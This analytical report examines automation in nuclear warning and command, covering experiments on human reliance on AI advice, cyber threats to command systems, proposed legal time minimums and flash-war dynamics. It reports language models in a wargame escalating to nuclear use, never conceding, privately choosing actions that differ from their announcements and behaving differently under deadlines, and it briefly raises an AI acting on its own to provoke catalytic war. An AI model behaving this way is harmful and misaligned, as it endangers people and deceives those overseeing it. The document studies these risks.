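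A machine could add to these safeguards if it could lower confidence in a warning but not order a launch. It would compare every alarm with the raw sensor data, and an alarm would go to the president only if both the officers and the program rated it credible. The program's mistakes would cause some real attacks to go unreported until the first explosions. The danger depends, as before, on whether the country's forces can wait that long to respond.

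## How people and AI models decide under a deadline

When a warning system requires both an officer and a program to find an alarm credible, the officer is a second check only if the officer sometimes disagrees with the program. An officer who always agrees adds only formal approval and a short delay.

How a supervisor responds when the machine is wrong shows whether a person is still deciding. If a program makes 100 recommendations and 5 are mistaken, a supervisor who approves everything lets all 5 through. A supervisor who stops 80 per cent of the mistaken ones and 10 per cent of the sound ones lets 1 mistake through, but also blocks 9 or 10 sound recommendations. Blocking these, like requiring extra sensors, is a serious loss only where the action cannot wait.

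*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias, or undue reliance on a machine: acting on a wrong recommendation, and failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is ignoring a machine that is right. The paper's example of algorithm aversion is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By the paper's account, the crew, under extreme stress, overrode a combat system that had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

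One review found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. American missile-warning officers in the Cold War saw so many false indications that doubt must have become a habit. A better system would raise fewer false alarms, but its operators might be slower to doubt it when it failed.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

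Few experiments vary how much time experts have while giving them advice from a working AI system. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did this with 28 pathology staff, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI program's estimate on the screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

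The experimenters measured how far each person moved towards the AI's estimate:

*reliance = distance moved from the first estimate ÷ (distance moved + distance still left to the AI's estimate)*

Someone who first said 20 per cent, then saw the AI's figure of 40 and settled on 30, scores 0.5 for moving halfway to the AI's figure. The experimenters also counted the cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. A judgement was correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

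| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error working alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI advice | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |

On average, hurried pathologists with the AI did better than unhurried ones without it. That is a good argument for giving hurried people a machine's advice, though seeing the images a second time may have helped a little. The countdown did not make pathologists give in to wrong advice more often, but when they did give in, their errors were larger. Both results are tentative because there were only 19 cases in each condition. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency. The evidence that the countdown increased reliance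 on the AI is stronger, since a difference that large would appear less than 2 per cent of the time if the countdown had no effect.

Reliance was 0.06 lower for each step up a four-step scale of experience, which ran from under 5 years in the field to more than 15. The countdown raised reliance by about the same amount.

Other research on time pressure is less consistent than writers on the subject often assume. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which time pressure increased dependence on automation and another in which it reduced dependence. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats the increase as well established and uses it to test a new measure of reliance, which should be higher for programmers given one hour than for those given four.

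Some of the disagreement may come from when people get time to think. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI for ambulance crews, summarizes studies showing that people rely more on AI advice when they have had little time to look at the case beforehand, and accept it less blindly when they have enough time afterwards. In missile warning the machine's alert usually comes first, so officers can't form their own view beforehand. They have to judge the alert in the minutes that follow, which in June 1980 they spent comparing the displays with the sensors.

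### Cadets, the public and wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an earlier and much larger experiment on a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person did ten rounds with either ten or seven seconds to look. An "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then offered an opinion that was right or wrong at random. The person could then change their answer.

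People switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds gave people both less time to look and a more obscured picture, so the experiment cannot show whether haste or difficulty caused the increase. The results on knowledge of AI were clearer. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for people with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most.

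In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9 per cent. Among only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting for age, sex and skill.

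Training may explain the gap, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to refuse advice. Skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the analysis adjusted for practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time, and conclude that aversion was the more common error. The 45 per cent figure is doubtful because it seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. The public sample would have seen AI advice in about 1,560 easier rounds in total (702 people, five rounds each, with AI advice in four of nine conditions), which is close to the count of 1,592 behind the percentage.

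The cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing" as when it was described as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is sensible if the label is accurate, but it gives whoever writes the label some influence over the decision.

A person can also approve a machine's recommendations because of orders rather than bias. Israel used a system called Lavender to list suspected militants in Gaza. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) repeats testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers that a human check took as little as 20 seconds and only confirmed that the target was male, but calls this largely unverified. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders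 had accepted. If so, commanders made part of the decision about each strike earlier, when they accepted those levels.

### When the game has a last turn

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had large language models make the decisions, with no human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two invented nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

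On each turn, both models assessed the crisis, forecast the rival's move and announced an intention. Each then privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The action did not have to match the announcement. Nuclear threats and strikes carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an "accident" that escalated the action by one to three steps.

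At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side.

Nine of the games could run up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won. The table's win counts exclude the three games in which a model played a copy of itself.

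| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins by Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Wins by GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Wins by Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| Games that reached all-out nuclear war | 0 | 3 |

GPT-5.2 usually held back and lost when it had no deadline, but it used nuclear weapons in every game that had one. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice.

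The sample is small, and GPT-5.2 played Gemini, the weakest player overall, more often in the games with a deadline. Its games against Claude are a fairer comparison. GPT-5.2 lost all three without a deadline and won all three with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference and its three wins had fallen at random among those six games, all three would have been deadline games one time in 20.

These deadlines ended the game, so a side that was behind and showed restraint on the last turn was certain to lose. They did not shorten the time for thinking, since a model could reason as long on turn 15 as on turn 1. The closest real equivalent to such a deadline is the moment when a president must launch silo missiles or lose them. But a president who lets that moment pass still has missiles on submarines, whereas Payne's games ended at the deadline.

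Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate because they came with particular scenarios. In one, the player reads that failure to strike first means certain destruction. In another, it reads that "all options must be considered" when the alternative is national annihilation. A model that then uses nuclear weapons may be responding to this wording rather than to the deadline. The scenario about mining rights is better evidence of the deadline's effect, because it has a 15-turn deadline and no threat to the country's survival. GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both games it played there, and won both.

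The scoring also favoured escalation. The side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to how much more violent its action was, and threats of strategic attack counted in full only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. The 95 per cent figure therefore partly measures how well the models understood what the rules rewarded.

In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, and that games between AI models can't tell us about human crises because they provide data only about models. They also suggest that the models escalate because of the texts they are trained on. The published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with little on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early, and governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons.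 A model trained on those texts would learn the threats but not the doubts that governments keep private.

Their objection is right about presidents, but it matters less if a government wants a model to advise one, because the government then needs to know how models behave. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have judged it the most cautious of the three, and would have been badly surprised in a crisis with a time limit. Newer versions have since replaced all three models, as Payne expected, and may behave differently, but the reason for testing with and without a deadline applies to any model.

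### Who can stand in for a commander

Horowitz and Kahn assumed that members of the public could stand in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft, because they saw no reason for the two groups to differ. Three years later, cadets differed from the public by a factor of two, which is a reason to be cautious about treating cadets as a guide to the officers who will command. The cadets were about 23 years old and received a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course's marks for taking part.

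The more experienced pathologists relied less on the machine, which suggests that senior officers might defer to machines less than cadets do. But pathologists gain experience by judging real cases, and nobody has ever judged a real nuclear attack. A president therefore has no comparable experience, and senior warning officers have experience only of false alarms. These results apply more easily to an air-defence crew, which identifies objects quickly and repeatedly, than to a president facing a single unfamiliar decision.

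The experiments also tested people one at a time. In 1979 and 1980, several command posts exposed the errors by comparing what they saw. A group could catch mistakes that its members would miss alone, or a confident senior officer could persuade the others to share a mistake. Kahn and colleagues propose experiments with teams, partly to test what happens when standing procedures tell people to trust an algorithm too much.

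Rautenbach wants researchers to run wargames with human players dozens or hundreds of times, changing one thing, such as whether the players have AI advice. Military wargames are usually too elaborate to repeat like that, though a single game can still be influential. Proud Prophet, an American game played in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, and Rautenbach credits it with helping to turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. Simpler games would let researchers compare a six-minute conference with a twenty-minute one. But they would not reproduce fear, because the players would know that nobody will die, and *From 911 to Hospital* cites evidence that stress narrows attention and makes people less flexible. Researchers would therefore find it hard to predict from these games whether a frightened commander would cling to the machine's advice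 or reject it, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

### Five seconds by law

In April 2026, after reports that the American military was using AI to help choose targets in Iran, the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt.

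According to ARI, people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of what is happening. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which more time adds little. One of ARI's sources is a 2017 laboratory study of how long drivers in automated cars need to understand the traffic around them. A driver needs to know what is on the road, but a military operator may need to know why a vehicle is there and who is inside, and looking at the screen for longer will not always reveal that.

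ARI also writes that when operators have ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot accidents of 2003, manual and automatic modes are effectively the same because the operator cannot process and override a recommendation in time. If that is right, a five-second minimum permits decision windows that are too short. ARI presents five seconds as the lower limit of what is possible, and says that operators also need training, well-designed displays and a culture in which they question the machine.

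The exemption covers the cases with the least time to decide. A ship's last-ditch gun has only about five seconds to stop a subsonic missile, so a mandatory five-second pause would leave no time to fire. The rule would mostly apply to attacks on vehicles, buildings and people, where the operator can often take a minute or more. A five-second pause would barely slow these attacks, but it would also provide very little protection, and a unit under pressure to move quickly could treat the legal minimum as the normal allowance.

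Congress would also have to decide whether the time window applies to each target, since an operator with five seconds for ten simultaneous targets has only half a second for each. It would also have to decide what happens if the operator does nothing. ARI wants weapons that wait for a person's approval to be the legal default, but a rule that sets only the length of the window could also be met by a weapon that fires unless the operator vetoes it within five seconds.

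The proposal would do more to create a record than to protect human judgement. ARI argues that a legal minimum would require a commander who removes the human decision to do so openly and explain why. That holds for waivers, which Congress would be notified of. A general exemption for defensive systems would not produce a notice each time, so the effect of the rule would depend heavily on how broadly the armed forces defined defence.

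No fixed minimum time can guarantee real judgement, because the time a person needs depends on what they have to check. An operator matching a silhouette to a chart may need seven seconds. Officers waiting for radar to confirm a satellite's warning of an intercontinental attack need about nine minutes. ARI also wants the military to certify AI systems before buying them, which would at least show operators where a system is known to fail. Congress could go further and require evidence that operators catch errors. An armed service could plant wrong recommendations in its exercises and report how many its crews stopped when given five, ten or thirty seconds. If crews given five seconds stopped wrong recommendations no more often than right ones, the law would only have added a delay.

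## Cyberattack on warning and command systems as an argument for and against automation

In 1979 and 1980, accidental faults put imaginary missiles on American warning displays. An intruder in the network could do the same deliberately, at the worst moment of a crisis, and might also be able to stop a president's order from reaching the crews. Supporters of automated retaliation consider this danger one of their best arguments. Opponents see it as a reason against automation, because anyone who can break into a command system can probably break into an automatic launcher too.

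### Blinding, deceiving and cutting off

Blinding the sensors delays the first warning. If the satellites failed, radars would give the first sign of an intercontinental attack, about ten minutes after launch in Blair's timeline. Officers would need about three minutes to assess it and six to reach and brief the president, which would take until about minute 19. The order to launch silo missiles has to go out by about minute 23, so the president would have four minutes to decide instead of 13, with only one kind of sensor to rely on.

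An enemy could cut off missile warning without a cyberattack. The Congressional Research Service notes that US intelligence has described Russian and Chinese work on systems that could disrupt or destroy satellites. Officers would at least notice if a satellite stopped working, but they would not know they had lost warning if an intruder made a working satellite report no missiles.

False attack data also use up time because officers have to check them, as they did for 32 minutes on 3 June 1980. An intruder could send repeated false alarms until officers began to doubt a real one.

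Cutting the link between the leader and the forces leaves less time to decide. A president who expects the link to fail in ten minutes has ten minutes to decide, even if the enemy's missiles will take longer to arrive and the submarines are well hidden. For a state that plans to ride out an attack, a cut link is therefore the most serious of these threats, because such a state can tolerate blinded or deceived sensors fairly well.

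### The same weakness, used both ways

Automation appears to guarantee retaliation even if a cyberattack cuts communications. If missiles will launch without an order, an enemy gains nothing by blocking the order, and an enemy who knows this has less reason to attack the network. Predelegation has a similar effect, since a submarine captain who already has permission to retaliate does not need a working link to Washington.

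In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Lindsay (2019) illustrates the objection to automation with *Dr. Strangelove*, the 1964 film in which a Soviet doomsday machine will go off automatically if anyone attacks the country. The title character assumes the machine is reliable, but Lindsay points out that hackers with a remote connection could disable it by disconnecting its sensors or blocking its launch commands. They could also set it off, either on purpose or by making a mistake during the intrusion.

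What an intruder would have to do depends on the rule that the designers chose:

| Launch if | To set it off | To switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect incoming missiles | Feed in false tracks | Blind the sensors or hide the tracks |
| Headquarters falls silent | Cut the link | Fake a signal from headquarters |
| Sensors detect explosions and headquarters falls silent | Fake the explosions and cut the link | Hide the explosions or fake the signal |

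A rule that launches when headquarters falls silent is the worst choice against hackers, because cutting the link would trigger a launch, and automation was supposed to protect against that attack. Requiring the system to detect explosions as well makes a false launch much harder to cause, but an intruder could then prevent a launch by either hiding the explosions or faking contact with headquarters. Designers can reduce the risk of a false launch by accepting a greater risk that the system fails to launch, or the reverse, but no rule eliminates both risks.

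Lindsay expects serious intrusions into nuclear command systems to come mostly from other nuclear powers, because they require long reconnaissance and testing, and because the intruder will want nuclear forces of its own in case the operation fails. A nuclear rival has no reason to set off missiles aimed at itself. It would want to be able to disable them, and it would keep that ability secret so that the owner didn't repair the flaw. Lindsay regards this secrecy as the most dangerous of the 21 routes to escalation that he lists. The owner still believes that its deterrent works while the intruder knows that it doesn't, so both have reason to stand firm in a crisis.

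An automatic launcher would make this problem worse, because a single hidden flaw could disable the whole system. If a dozen captains instead keep their launch authorization in a safe, an intruder could not disable them with a single piece of code, but might still sabotage their missiles.

Attackers are less likely to plan to set the system off, but an intruder who was only mapping the network could do it by mistake. A third party could also set it off to provoke a war between two nuclear states, which strategists call a catalytic war. In their scenarios, the third party is usually a smaller nuclear power, an ally or a terrorist group. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) raises the possibility that it could soon be an AI system acting on its own behalf.

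Lindsay writes that the difficulty of getting covert control over a nuclear command system "cannot be overstated". Stuxnet, the sabotage program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, took years to prepare, and its target was only a fuel plant. States have nevertheless tried similar attacks. During the Cold War, an American programme called Canopy Wing combined electronic warfare with information operations to weaken the Soviet Union's control of its forces, and the United States has reportedly manipulated data inside North Korean missile systems.

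The difficulty of hacking these systems weakens both arguments equally. Anyone who thinks hackers could never reach an automatic launcher should also doubt that they could cut off a president's communications. Supporters of automation can still argue that nuclear explosions would destroy communication links without any hacking, but that argument predates computer networks and does not depend on cyberattack.

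An intruder can also deceive people through the same network, but people have some sources of information outside it. In 1980 officers compared displays and spoke to the sensor sites, and to deceive them an intruder would have had to corrupt all of these sources at once. The greater risk with people is probably that they would disbelieve a true warning or a genuine order once they suspected an intrusion.

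### What 115 teams did

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested how people react to the news that a rival can break into their nuclear command system. They ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, both online and at universities, military colleges and a weapons laboratory. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years' professional experience.

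Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of "Our State", a nuclear power facing an equally strong neighbour, "Other State". In the first scenario Other State stirs up a revolt in a region of Our State and claims to rule it. In the second it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The organisers gave each team one of four combinations of two facts:

- An exploit, meaning a cyber weapon that would probably cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown time.
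- A vulnerability, meaning intelligence that Other State held the same weapon against them, with no clear way to fix the flaw.

Some teams had both the exploit and the vulnerability, some had only one, and some had neither. Nobody played the other side. In each scenario, a team chose from a list of sixteen actions and wrote out its plan, and the players then answered surveys individually.

| | Neither | Vulnerability only | Exploit only | Both |
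|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alert, first scenario | 28% | 28% | 41% | 38% |
| Used the exploit, first scenario | – | – | 45% | about half that rate |
| Used the exploit, second scenario | – | – | 82% | 92% |
| Used nuclear weapons, first scenario | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 0 | 0 | 21% | 11% |

No team's plan linked a nuclear strike to fear about the vulnerability, although many strategists expect a state that fears losing control of its weapons to fire them early. In the second scenario, the teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to put their forces on alert. Among players on those teams, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. One player doubted whether "our nuclear deterrence was real".

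Teams with neither card also used no nuclear weapons, so the zeros in the table do not by themselves show that the vulnerability restrained anyone. The effect of the exploit is clearer. With about 29 teams in each condition, 21 per cent is about six teams and 11 per cent about three. If the exploit had made no difference, the chance of all nine being teams that held it would have been less than 1 in 500. The difference between six teams and three could easily be due to chance.

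Schneider and colleagues attribute the exploit's effect to overconfidence. The cards described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly the same uncertain terms, but players trusted the exploit and often assumed they could repair the vulnerability. In the second scenario, a little over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams whose written plans described a campaign against Other State's nuclear forces, 39 included a cyberattack on its command system.

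Worryingly, though, Schneider and colleagues report that "many teams" responded to the vulnerability by predelegating or automating the use of nuclear weapons. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another wanted to disable part of its command system so that the rest would work autonomously. A third gave lower commanders authority to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell Other State. A fourth would publicly "announce" that every nuclear site could retaliate on its own if Other State used nuclear weapons or if the country lost the war. The quotation marks around "announce" are the team's own, and may mean that the announcement was a bluff.

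This evidence is much weaker than the figures in the table. It comes from what teams wrote in their plans, and Schneider and colleagues give no rate, so "many" could mean a handful of teams or half of them. Teams that wrote "dead hand" on a form also didn't have to overcome admirals' objections or make the system work. Still, they were under no pressure to launch within minutes. They turned to automation because they doubted that their orders would get through, which is the argument from the cut link.

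The plan to retaliate after an attack on the command system would have been especially dangerous. In the second scenario, more than four in five teams that held an exploit used it. If one of those teams had attacked a team with this plan, the intrusion would have authorised the attacked team's commanders to start a nuclear war. The warning to Other State might have prevented the intrusion, but the game had no opponent to test this.

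Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon stronger than a real one is likely to be. They concede that it could work that well only against a highly centralised command system with very few backups.

### Few hubs or many

Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, takes up that concession and asks how a network's shape affects the danger. A network with many small nodes and several routes between them, like the internet, keeps working after losing many nodes at random, while one that depends on a few hubs can collapse after losing two or three of them. States build hubs anyway because they are efficient, and because a government wants very few places to be able to issue a launch order.

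American warning sensors are now numerous and varied, so an attack on one of them would achieve little. But they send their data to a small number of processing centres, which have become the more valuable targets. Schneider combines this distinction with a second one, whether the nuclear network shares parts with the conventional forces:

| | A few large hubs | Many small nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | An attack meant for the conventional war hits nuclear command, and the victim escalates | Complexity causes accidents |
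| Nuclear only | An enemy can be sure what it will disable, and may strike first | Safest against cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

These hypotheses come from network theory, and nobody has tested them against real attacks on nuclear command. They fit the wargame reasonably well, though, since the players who were most certain they could disable the enemy took the greatest risks.

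Schneider thinks disabling a command post would be the most dangerous cyberattack but also one of the least likely to succeed. She worries more about an attack on the data. As the programs that combine sensor data become harder to understand, even a small manipulation could lead operators to distrust everything on their screens. If forces were on alert and commanders already had permission to fire, a cyberattack that did only minor damage could then lead to an accidental launch. Predelegation and automation, which the vulnerable teams chose as protection, would therefore make the most probable kind of attack more dangerous. The record so far is somewhat reassuring, since it suggests to Schneider that people have been overly cautious about nuclear false alarms.

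Her argument also distinguishes predelegation from automation more sharply than the wargame does. Predelegation adds command nodes that an enemy has to find and disable, whereas automation that merges every sensor into one launch decision adds another hub.

### Old equipment and new code

Much of the American warning and command system that a cyberattack would target is old. According to the Congressional Research Service, the E-4B, the aircraft from which a president could command a nuclear war, is a version of one delivered in the 1970s, and the aircraft that relays orders to submarines dates from 1989. The satellites are newer. The current missile-warning satellites were first launched in 2011 and the current communications satellites in 2010. Sustaining and replacing the whole system will cost an estimated $154 billion from 2025 to 2034.

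Officials at the agency that maintains American warheads think that, because current weapons are old, they contain little computer technology at risk, according to GAO findings reprinted by HSToday. The weapons due after 2030 may contain more. Cortino and Murphy see a similar change in communications, which increasingly depend on internet-like networks and digital services that may be unproven under attack. The replacement for the E-4B will not be ready until the mid to late 2030s, so the United States will operate old and new equipment side by side for about a decade.

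Public audits reveal only some of the weaknesses. FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration* describes an older GAO audit, which found that the agency had fully adopted only four of six basic security practices for its ordinary computers, including those used to design weapons. Those computers cannot send a launch order. Defense Daily's *Air Force's Nuclear Command, Control and Communications Face Challenges, GAO Says* reports on another audit, which found that the Air Force had concentrated on short-term upkeep of its command systems and lacked the resources for their long-term needs.

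The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) opened an audit in January of how well the Pentagon reduces cyber risks in its high-risk nuclear command systems. US law already requires a yearly assessment of whether the command system could withstand cyberattack. In its defence act for fiscal year 2022, Congress also ordered an independent "Failsafe Review" of risks, including cyber ones, that could lead to the unauthorised or inadvertent use of nuclear weapons.

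Artificial intelligence could make intrusion easier. Cortino and Murphy warn that AI could slow a response by disrupting orders or sensor data. They add that AI-enabled cyberattacks might harass parts of the system in ways that look like preparation for war, and might make the wrong country appear responsible. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) reports that AI already supports cyber operations and calls for fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state. It argues that older reviews assumed systems behave largely as designed, which may no longer be true.

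If AI makes software flaws easy to find, it will weaken some defences more than others. Schneider relies on varied equipment for protection, because an enemy has to find a separate flaw, and a separate way in, for each kind. AI can reduce the work of finding flaws, but it does much less to help an intruder reach a buried cable or a radio link that is hard to intercept, or predict how officers will react when a system fails. Defenders can use the same tools and have the advantage of the source code, but they also have to install the repairs in old equipment that must never stop working. On balance, AI of this kind probably strengthens the case for physical isolation and for equipment simple enough to check completely, and an automatic launcher fed by many sensors would have neither property.

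### Comparing the remedies

Redundancy is the standard defence. Lindsay recommends backup sensors, links and ways of authenticating orders, varied enough that one flaw cannot affect them all. Variety matters more than the number of backups. If an enemy has a 20 per cent chance of cutting each of four independent links, it will cut all four about once in 625 attempts. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that all four share a flaw the enemy has found, the chance of losing them all rises to about 5 per cent, and adding a fifth link of the same type would hardly reduce it. Variety is expensive, and engineers find it hard to make dissimilar systems work together. Hardening the few hubs is cheaper, but Schneider calls that a risky bet because nobody can prove in advance that the defenders will succeed.

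Separating nuclear from conventional networks would reduce the chance that an attack in a conventional war hits nuclear command by mistake. By Schneider's reasoning, it would also show an enemy which network to attack, so separation is safest when the nuclear network has many nodes of its own. American policy may be moving away from separation. The Congressional Research Service reports that officials have discussed integrating nuclear and conventional command systems and want to use commercial systems as well.

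Manual fallbacks can be immune to hacking if they are simple enough. They include generators, voice calls between people who know each other, printed codes and crews who practise without their screens. Schneider recommends manual operations along with distributed networks, so that the system loses its functions gradually instead of all at once. One player in the wargame wanted to go back to analogue command altogether. But manual methods are slow, which rules them out if silo missiles have to launch within minutes.

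Riding out an attack removes that obstacle, because a message that takes six hours to reach a submarine is then fast enough. It also makes false attack data far less dangerous, since explosions on the ground are much harder to fake than tracks on a screen. It does not by itself protect the communications link, so a ride-out posture needs redundant or manual communications more than a prompt-launch posture does. Delegating launch authority in advance, for use only after confirmed nuclear explosions, would address the remaining risk that every link fails without adding new software for an intruder to attack.

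The remedies suit rich states with submarines. Lindsay thinks the danger is greatest when a state with a small arsenal and weak cyber defences, such as North Korea, faces a stronger state that is good at hacking, such as the United States. The weaker state can't easily afford varied networks or count on surviving a first strike, so an automatic response may look like the only way to guarantee retaliation. But it would also be the least able to keep intruders out of the automatic system, or to notice that someone had disabled it.

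## Machine-speed warfare and the fear of being slower

A weak state may automate because it could lose everything in a first strike. Strong states usually argue instead that a rival will automate first and win by being faster. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made this argument in an Associated Press story carried by The Republic. He wants to give more autonomy to swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles to compete with rivals such as China that could do the same.

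The fear of being slower adds little to the case for automating nuclear retaliation, but it has more force in conventional fighting. A rival that decides faster also shoots sooner, which leaves the other side less time to react.

### The faster cycle

The idea that speed gives an advantage comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and strategist, who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting (making sense of what one sees), deciding and acting. A pilot who completes the cycle faster acts on newer information, while the slower pilot keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. ARI accepts that AI speeds up observing and orienting. It finds the operational case for removing the person strongest where jamming cuts the link to human controllers, because an autonomous weapon can still continue its mission.

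The value of speed depends on the target. If a truck-mounted launcher stops for 15 minutes to fire and then drives away, a force that needs 20 minutes to find, confirm and hit it will miss, while one that needs 10 minutes will destroy it. Against a bridge or a runway, the faster force gains almost nothing, because the target cannot move.

Faster analysis also puts more pressure on the person who approves the strike. If staff take six hours to prepare a strike and a commander takes ten minutes to approve it, approval is under 3 per cent of the cycle, and removing it would save little time. If software cuts preparation to ten minutes, the same ten-minute approval becomes half the cycle. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, condenses hours or days of work into minutes. A military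 that automates only the analysis should therefore expect growing pressure to automate the approval too.

### Flash war

If both sides shorten their decision cycles, their automated forces may react to each other and escalate before anyone in charge can intervene. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, calls this a "flash war".

Suppose two opposing systems each answer every attack with one that is 20 per cent stronger. One exchange takes 30 seconds, and commanders need ten minutes to understand the situation and step in. By then there have been 20 exchanges, and the attacks are 38 times as heavy as the first. If each response had been 20 per cent weaker than the attack before it, the attacks would have shrunk to about 1 per cent of the original. If a person had taken ten minutes to approve each response, there would have been only one exchange.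 Speed is dangerous here because it lets the escalation compound before commanders can step in.

The term "flash war" refers to the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index, already down that day, dropped about 600 more points in five minutes and regained most of that in the next twenty. American regulators traced the crash to a fund that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, through a program that set its pace by trading volume and ignored price. High-speed traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Prices began to recover after the Chicago exchange's software halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prosecutors later charged a London trader with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he did not intend to fill, a tactic similar to an enemy feeding false data to an automated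 force.

In some ways, the comparison with the 2010 flash crash understates the danger of a flash war. An exchange can halt all trading at once, and after the crash exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades. Nobody can halt two armies at once or undo a strike, and a commander who pauses alone lets the enemy attack unopposed. Trading firms had also watched each other's programs for years, while two armies' programs would first interact in the war itself.

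The comparison with a market crash overstates the danger in other ways. Trading programs act within milliseconds, whereas missiles and drones take minutes or hours to arrive, and launchers have to reload. Only cyberattacks, jamming, or fighting between forces already very close to each other could escalate at close to market speed. Many trading programs also made the crash worse by shutting down, which left few buyers, whereas a weapon that shuts down when its data look strange usually makes escalation less likely.

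### Delegation as a game

Two states might accept this risk knowingly. Imagine that each must choose between keeping people in charge of decisions to attack and delegating them to machines. A state that delegates alone gains an advantage *a* from its speed, and its slower rival loses the same amount. Each automated force also brings a risk of accidents, which costs both states *r*. One state's results are then:

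- neither delegates: 0
- it alone delegates: *a − r*
- only the rival delegates: *−a − r*
- both delegate: *−2r*

If *a* is greater than *r*, delegating is better whatever the rival does. The invented numbers below show how the two situations differ.

| Outcome for one state | Speed worth 3, accident risk costs 1 | Speed worth 1, accident risk costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither delegates | 0 | 0 |
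| It alone delegates | 2 | −2 |
| Only the rival delegates | −4 | −4 |
| Both delegate | −2 | −6 |

When the advantage of speed outweighs the risk, each state delegates the decision to machines and both end up with a payoff of −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get by waiting. Hunting mobile launchers may be such a case. A promise to wait is hard to trust because each state gains by breaking it, and inspectors can count missiles far more easily than they can check whether software waits for a person. When the risk outweighs the advantage of speed, each state does better by waiting, even if its rival has already delegated. Nuclear retaliation by a state with hidden submarines fits this case, since speed gains it little and a mistake could be catastrophic.

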